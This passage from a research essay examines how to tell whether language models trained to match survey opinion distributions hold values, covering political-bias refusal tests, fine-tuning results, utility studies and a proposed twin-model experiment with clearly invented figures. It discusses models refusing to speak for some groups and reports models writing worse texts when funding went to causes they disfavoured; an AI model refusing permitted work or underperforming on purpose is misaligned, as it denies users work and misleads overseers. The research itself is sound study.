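Graders can also miss a refusal that sounds helpful. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply appeared helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

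OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. Refusals were rare. When OpenAI's models showed bias, they more often presented opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's charged language. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, but this result is for the overall bias score, not refusals in particular.

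Anthropic counts every refusal, while OpenAI counts only those that lack a valid justification under its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's definition makes sense for checking whether a model follows the company's rules. It is less useful for finding hidden values, because it excludes refusals that the rules permit, even if the rules themselves affect one side more.

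Equal refusal rates are the ideal in both companies' tests, but they could be an error in a distribution-matched model. If 3% of one group and 1% of another decline a survey question, the model should refuse three times as often for the first group.

### Refusals from lack of ability

A model may also refuse because it can't do what the user wants. Bućan and colleagues, whose own seven models refused only 1.19% of the time, cite a 2025 study by Kabir which found that refusals often stem from gaps in ability rather than safety rules. Kabir also found that some models have much richer internal representations of political ideas than others, so a model might refuse to speak for a viewpoint because it has little grasp of it.

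Refusals caused by gaps in a model's knowledge can easily be mistaken for refusals based on values. If a model knows one side's arguments better, it will refuse to represent the other side more often, which can look like an objection to that side's views. A model that refuses whenever it knows little about a group may seem committed to not misrepresenting anyone.

An experimenter could give the model some of the group's real survey answers. Refusals from an objection to the group's opinions shouldn't become less common when the model learns more about those opinions. Refusals from lack of ability should become less common, but so should refusals from a commitment to accuracy, because the model can now represent the group better.

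To tell whether a model refuses because it is committed to representing people accurately or because it lacks the ability, the experimenter needs a task that the model can do but that would misrepresent people. For example, the prompt could give a full count of a town's opinions and ask for a report that presents a view held by 5% of residents as the majority's. The false report is as easy to write as a true one, so lack of ability would not explain a refusal. A refusal would therefore count as evidence of the commitment, unless the model also refused to write falsehoods unrelated to representing people.

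### Two groups in two countries

An example with invented counts shows how the readings differ. In country A, 80% of rural residents and 20% of urban residents support a policy. In country B the percentages are reversed, and the model has seen much less survey data from there. An experimenter asks the model 1,000 times to answer as a random member of each group, and counts how often it refuses. The first row of the table also gives the number of people per 1,000 who declined the question in the real survey.

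| | A, rural (80% support) | A, urban (20% support) | B, rural (20% support) | B, urban (80% support) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-response | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Policy on the whole topic | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Commitment not to misrepresent | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Objection to supporting the policy | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Observed refusals | 78 | 24 | 55 | 112 |

The row for an objection assumes that the model refuses one time in ten when it would otherwise have said "support".

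The model refuses more often to speak for rural residents when the prompt names country A, and for urban residents when it names country B. The refusals therefore follow support for the policy, not whether people live in rural or urban areas. The results from country A alone might have led the experimenter to conclude that the model avoids speaking for rural people.

Human non-response can't explain this, because in both countries the people who decline most often are in the group that mostly opposes the policy. If the model were following a refusal policy that covered the whole topic, we would expect equal counts, but the gaps are 54 in country A and 57 in country B, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 25. A commitment not to misrepresent people explains why the model refuses more often overall in country B, but not why it refuses more for one group than the other within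 each country.

The objection comes closest to fitting the counts, since it predicts a gap of 60 in both countries. It fits the two counts from country A almost exactly, but leaves 35 refusals unexplained for country B's rural residents and 32 for its urban ones. These could occur because the model knows little about country B, and so either can't answer for people there or is committed to not misrepresenting them. More than one reading can be true of the same model, so the experimenter shouldn't expect a single row to fit all the counts.

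The gap between the groups could still have come from a one-sided rule that the model learned during assistant training. The experimenter could test this by repeating the survey training starting from the pretrained weights. If the gap disappeared, assistant training would be the likely source. The pretraining text or the survey data would be more likely if it remained. Neither result alone would show whether the model has a first-order value. A tendency to work against the policy in tasks the model agrees to perform would be stronger evidence that it does.

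## How the model behaves outside survey questions

A request for an essay on prison reform, or for help deciding how to vote, has no target distribution, so something else must determine what the model writes. The three views disagree about what that is, so such requests are the best way to tell the views apart.

In each of the following three tasks, the prompt names no population. One user asks how to vote in a referendum on abolishing the death penalty, and another asks for an essay on the subject. In the third task, the model acts as an agent with $1,000 to give to groups campaigning on either side.

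| Task | No first-order values | Only second-order commitments | Hidden defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the vote | It follows cues about the user, and varies between draws when there are none | It helps the user weigh both sides, or asks whose views should count | It tilts towards the same side for most users |
| Essay | A draw may take a side, but the side changes with small changes of wording | It covers the main positions, equally or in proportion | The same side gets the better arguments under many wordings |
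| Gift of $1,000 | Neither side gains consistently | It splits the money, or asks how to divide it | The same side gets more, run after run |

In the first column, where the prompt names nobody, a model without first-order values might reproduce the split of opinion in the population it learned from and write 60 essays for abolition and 40 against. The experimenter therefore has to compare the split in the essays with the training target as well as with an even split.

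### Letters and prose

Jo tested whether training a model to match survey answers changes how it talks. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA. As in SubPOP, the loss covered only the answer letters, but the prompts named no group, so the target was the American public as a whole. The model's mean distance from the human answers was 0.22 over the whole dataset before this training and 0.13 on held-out test questions afterward.

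Jo also trained separate copies on single topics, such as religion or gender, and tested each copy on seven other topics. The match improved in every combination but one. Training on politics or on COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

Jo put eight open questions to the trained and untrained models and collected 100 answers to each. Most of the questions had nothing to do with opinion, such as a request for a joke, but two asked what the model thought about the death penalty and about universal healthcare. Jo found no discernible difference between the models. On survey questions, the trained model chose answer letters much more like the American public did, but it apparently discussed politics as before.

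This is possible because training can reduce a loss on letters by changing how the network handles lettered options, without changing how it writes prose. Two of Jo's other results fit this explanation. The trained model got worse at a general-knowledge test that also uses lettered options, so the training affected much more than opinions, but in the same format. And when Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which are words, its prose did change: it wrote shorter replies, left about a third of its stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. That copy learned from about 870 questions, compared with about 1,050 in the survey training, so a shortage of questions doesn't explain why the survey-trained model's prose stayed the same.

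If this is right, Jo's model has different defaults for survey answers and for prose. When the prompt names no population, its multiple-choice answers approximate those of the American public, while its prose keeps whatever stance Meta's assistant training gave it.

The survey training may also have changed the model's opinions less than the drop in distance suggests. Jo adjusted only the untrained model's temperature, a setting that can spread probability more evenly over the options without changing their order. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.17, about half of the improvement from training, without changing which answer the model favoured on any question. If training mainly made the model less overconfident, its arguments about healthcare would probably change little.

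The evidence about prose answers is weak. Jo read them for general trends and did not count how many took each side. Even a careful count of 100 answers from each model would have missed most shifts smaller than about 14 percentage points. If both models presented the arguments on each side, as chat models often do, their answers had no lean for the training to change. The distribution-matched model was also built on a chat model, so the result does not show what would happen with a pretrained model, which has no assistant style to revert to.

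Model size could also matter. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones in ordinary models, using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The larger models were relatively consistent between the two formats, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. If large models draw on the same tendencies when choosing answer letters and when writing prose, training on answer letters might affect their prose more than it did with a billion parameters.

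### Ratings that changed moral judgments

There is evidence that training on survey answers can affect other behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate statements of personal values, such as one about choosing demanding goals and working to reach them. For each value, such as achievement or security, they trained a copy to give the lowest rating to statements of that value and its usual ratings to all others. They also trained a control copy on the same statements with its usual ratings throughout.

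The copies then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, a woman who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be less likely to side with her. The verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, by an average of 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 points. The score counts a point of probability twice if it moves from one verdict to the opposite one, so the largest shift is equivalent to about nine points of probability moving to the opposite verdict.

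The effect was uneven, and training models to rate conformity lower never moved their verdicts as expected. Nie and colleagues noticed that their conformity statements were mostly about following rules and showing restraint. When they rewrote the statements as active goals, the effect became positive in all three models. In text-based adventure games, the copies that rated achievement low scored fewer points, while low ratings for power had mixed effects.

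Nie and colleagues trained their models to give a value the lowest rating every time, not to match a distribution. That is a much more one-sided signal than a 60/40 target. They also asked the model what motivated its own actions, whereas Pew asks what people think. Both of their tests offered fixed options, so the results don't contradict Jo's finding about prose, and they list open-ended advice as something still to test. But their models were trained only on single digits and then judged stories differently, so training on bare survey answers can change behavior outside the survey.

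### Whether forced choices reveal coherent preferences

Prose is slow to score, and many researchers look for a model's values in forced choices instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 chat models pairs of outcomes and asked which one they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and the models could reply only "A" or "B".

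The researchers then tried to explain each model's choices with a utility for every outcome. In their Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. The fit improved with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Their best-known example is that GPT-4o would trade about ten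 American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again ranked some countries' people above others'. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The researchers also tested five chat models on survey questions and found that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the options, often shifted answers by more than countries typically differ.

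Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked every question in both orders because they found that models often express indifference by always picking "A" or always picking "B", and averaging the orders turns that habit into an even split. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed similar across seven languages and several sets of option labels. So the ranking is probably not random noise, but it could still be a tie-breaker. An employer who has to choose between candidates they consider equally good might always pick the one with the shorter commute without thinking that commutes matter much. To show more than a tie-breaker, a model would have to pass up the neutral option and choose to save fewer lives. Khan and colleagues allow that preferences may be stable in narrow settings.

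In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ranging from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41.3% of comparisons, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%. Reasoning raised the figures to 58.6% and 74.3%, but the larger model still scored lower.

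The standard is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of a dip, a pass rate of 74.3% would imply a chance of only about 5% per step, and 41.3% would imply about 14%. These models' choices aren't random, but they are less orderly than a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes suggests.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their behaviour. They confirmed that seven chat models ranked outcomes consistently, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know about the promises preferred the text written for a favoured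 outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred texts written after an appeal to make an effort 77% of the time. The models wrote worse when the funding was promised to a harmful cause.

Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but not reliably in how well they performed tasks. A person's values don't always show in the quality of her work either, so finding no effect on the quality of a model's work doesn't rule out effects elsewhere. Advice looks like a better place than task performance to search for the values of a model trained to match human opinion distributions.

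### What carries over to a distribution-matched model

All of these studies measured ordinary chat models. Their methods need some care with a model trained to reproduce a population's choices, because a 60/40 split can come from either a single mild preference or a population of speakers with firm, opposed preferences. The Thurstonian formula fits both equally well.

The same ambiguity affects the raw scores inside the network. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must choose with a single token, its selection rule is identical to the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. One can therefore read the scores for the answer letters as utilities. If a model matches a population that splits 60/40 between "support" and "oppose", its utility for "support" is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is just the population's log-odds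 of support.

A cycle in a model's choices can be a sign that it matches opinion accurately. A town might be split into three equal groups over how to spend a surplus. One group ranks schools above roads above police, another ranks roads above police above schools, and the last ranks police above schools above roads. Two-thirds of the town prefer schools to roads, two-thirds prefer roads to police, and two-thirds prefer police to schools. A model that matched the town perfectly would have the same cycle, although every resident's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means a transitivity test can't be applied unchanged to such a model.

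The test with seven versions transfers much better. If everyone in a population agrees that one version of an outcome is better than another, each consistent person who chooses the worse version over some alternative will also choose the better version over it. The share of people choosing the outcome therefore can't fall as the outcome improves, so a dip in a distribution-matched model's answers would be an error rather than a sign of real disagreement.

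Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model that is close to distribution-matched. They had Llama-3.3-70B play citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, asked six of these simulated citizens each forced-choice question, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce how their votes split. The targets were simulated, and six votes give only a rough estimate of a population. After training, the model agreed with the simulated majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%.

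On open questions, the trained model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities, which would mean that its answers had followed the new preferences. But the model already agreed with most of the majorities before training, so its answers could often have matched the new rankings without changing. Part of the training also favoured this outcome by penalising changes in the network's internal activity on ordinary instructions. Comparing the answers before and after training would show which explanation is right.

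### A proposed experiment with twin models

A more decisive test would be to train two copies of the same model on opposite opinions and compare how they behave outside survey questions. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

The researchers would start with two copies of a pretrained model, so that neither has an assistant's habits. They would choose a few hundred policy questions and train the first copy on a population's real answers. For the second, they would swap the shares of "support" and "oppose", so that a question with 70% support would have 30% instead. They would train both copies until they were equally close to their targets, which may take longer for the target further from the pretrained model's original answers. A third copy, trained on even splits, would show what the training does regardless of the target.

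The training prompts should not name a population. If they did, a copy could learn the shares as facts about Ohio, for example, and behave the same as its twin whenever Ohio wasn't mentioned. That possibility is worth testing with a separate pair of twins. Jo's result suggests adding another pair trained on written sentences instead of letters, in case training on letters alone doesn't affect the model's prose.

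The researchers would use three tasks that have no target distribution: writing letters to a newspaper, replying in an advice column and making gifts from a budget. Pretrained models can do all three by continuing from an opening line. For the gifts, the researchers would reverse the order of the options and allow the answers "Equal" and "Depends", as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does with moral dilemmas. People who didn't know which copy had written a text would judge which side it favoured and by how much.

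Two numbers summarise the results. The share of the training that carried over is the gap in support between the twins, divided by the 40-point gap between their targets. The shared lean is the twins' average support minus 50%.

| Invented result | Twin trained on 70% support | Twin trained on 30% support | Share carried over | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned leanings | 68% | 34% | 0.85 | +1 point |
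| Inherited default | 72% | 70% | 0.05 | +21 points |
| Some of each | 74% | 54% | 0.50 | +14 points |
| No lean in either | 51% | 49% | 0.05 | 0 |

With 400 texts from each twin, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two copies trained on the same data can differ by chance.

Differences that follow the population, as in the table's first row, suggest that the twins learned first-order leanings from the survey data. Letters to a newspaper are weak evidence of this, because the model may be writing each one as a person drawn from its population. The budget can distinguish between these explanations. A model that samples speakers would give everything to supporters of the policy in about 68 runs out of 100 and everything to opponents in the rest, while a model with a leaning of its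 own would give supporters somewhat more in nearly every run.

A shared lean suggests a default inherited from the pretrained model. In that case, the pretrained model itself and the copy trained on even splits should lean the same way. If only the trained copies lean, the cause is more likely something in the training format, such as a preference for whichever option came first.

When neither twin leans, the individual texts are more informative than the averages. If almost every text covers both sides evenly, that would suggest a second-order commitment, which would be surprising because the letter training doesn't reward balance within a single answer. One-sided texts that cancel out on average, and switch sides when the wording changes slightly, would fit the view that the model has no first-order values.

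None of these interpretations would explain a result in which each twin favored the minority view in its own population. Suppose the twin trained on 70% support argued for the policy in 35% of its letters, and the twin trained on 30% support did so in 65%. A learned leaning would produce the opposite pattern, an inherited default would push both twins in the same direction, and an even-handed model would take neither side. The reversal might come from an error in how the training matched option letters to answers, which ordinary survey questions would reveal. If the twins' survey answers matched their populations, they might be compensating for the majority by arguing the minority view more often. If so, they should switch sides when the prompt mentions that the newspaper has already printed mostly minority views.
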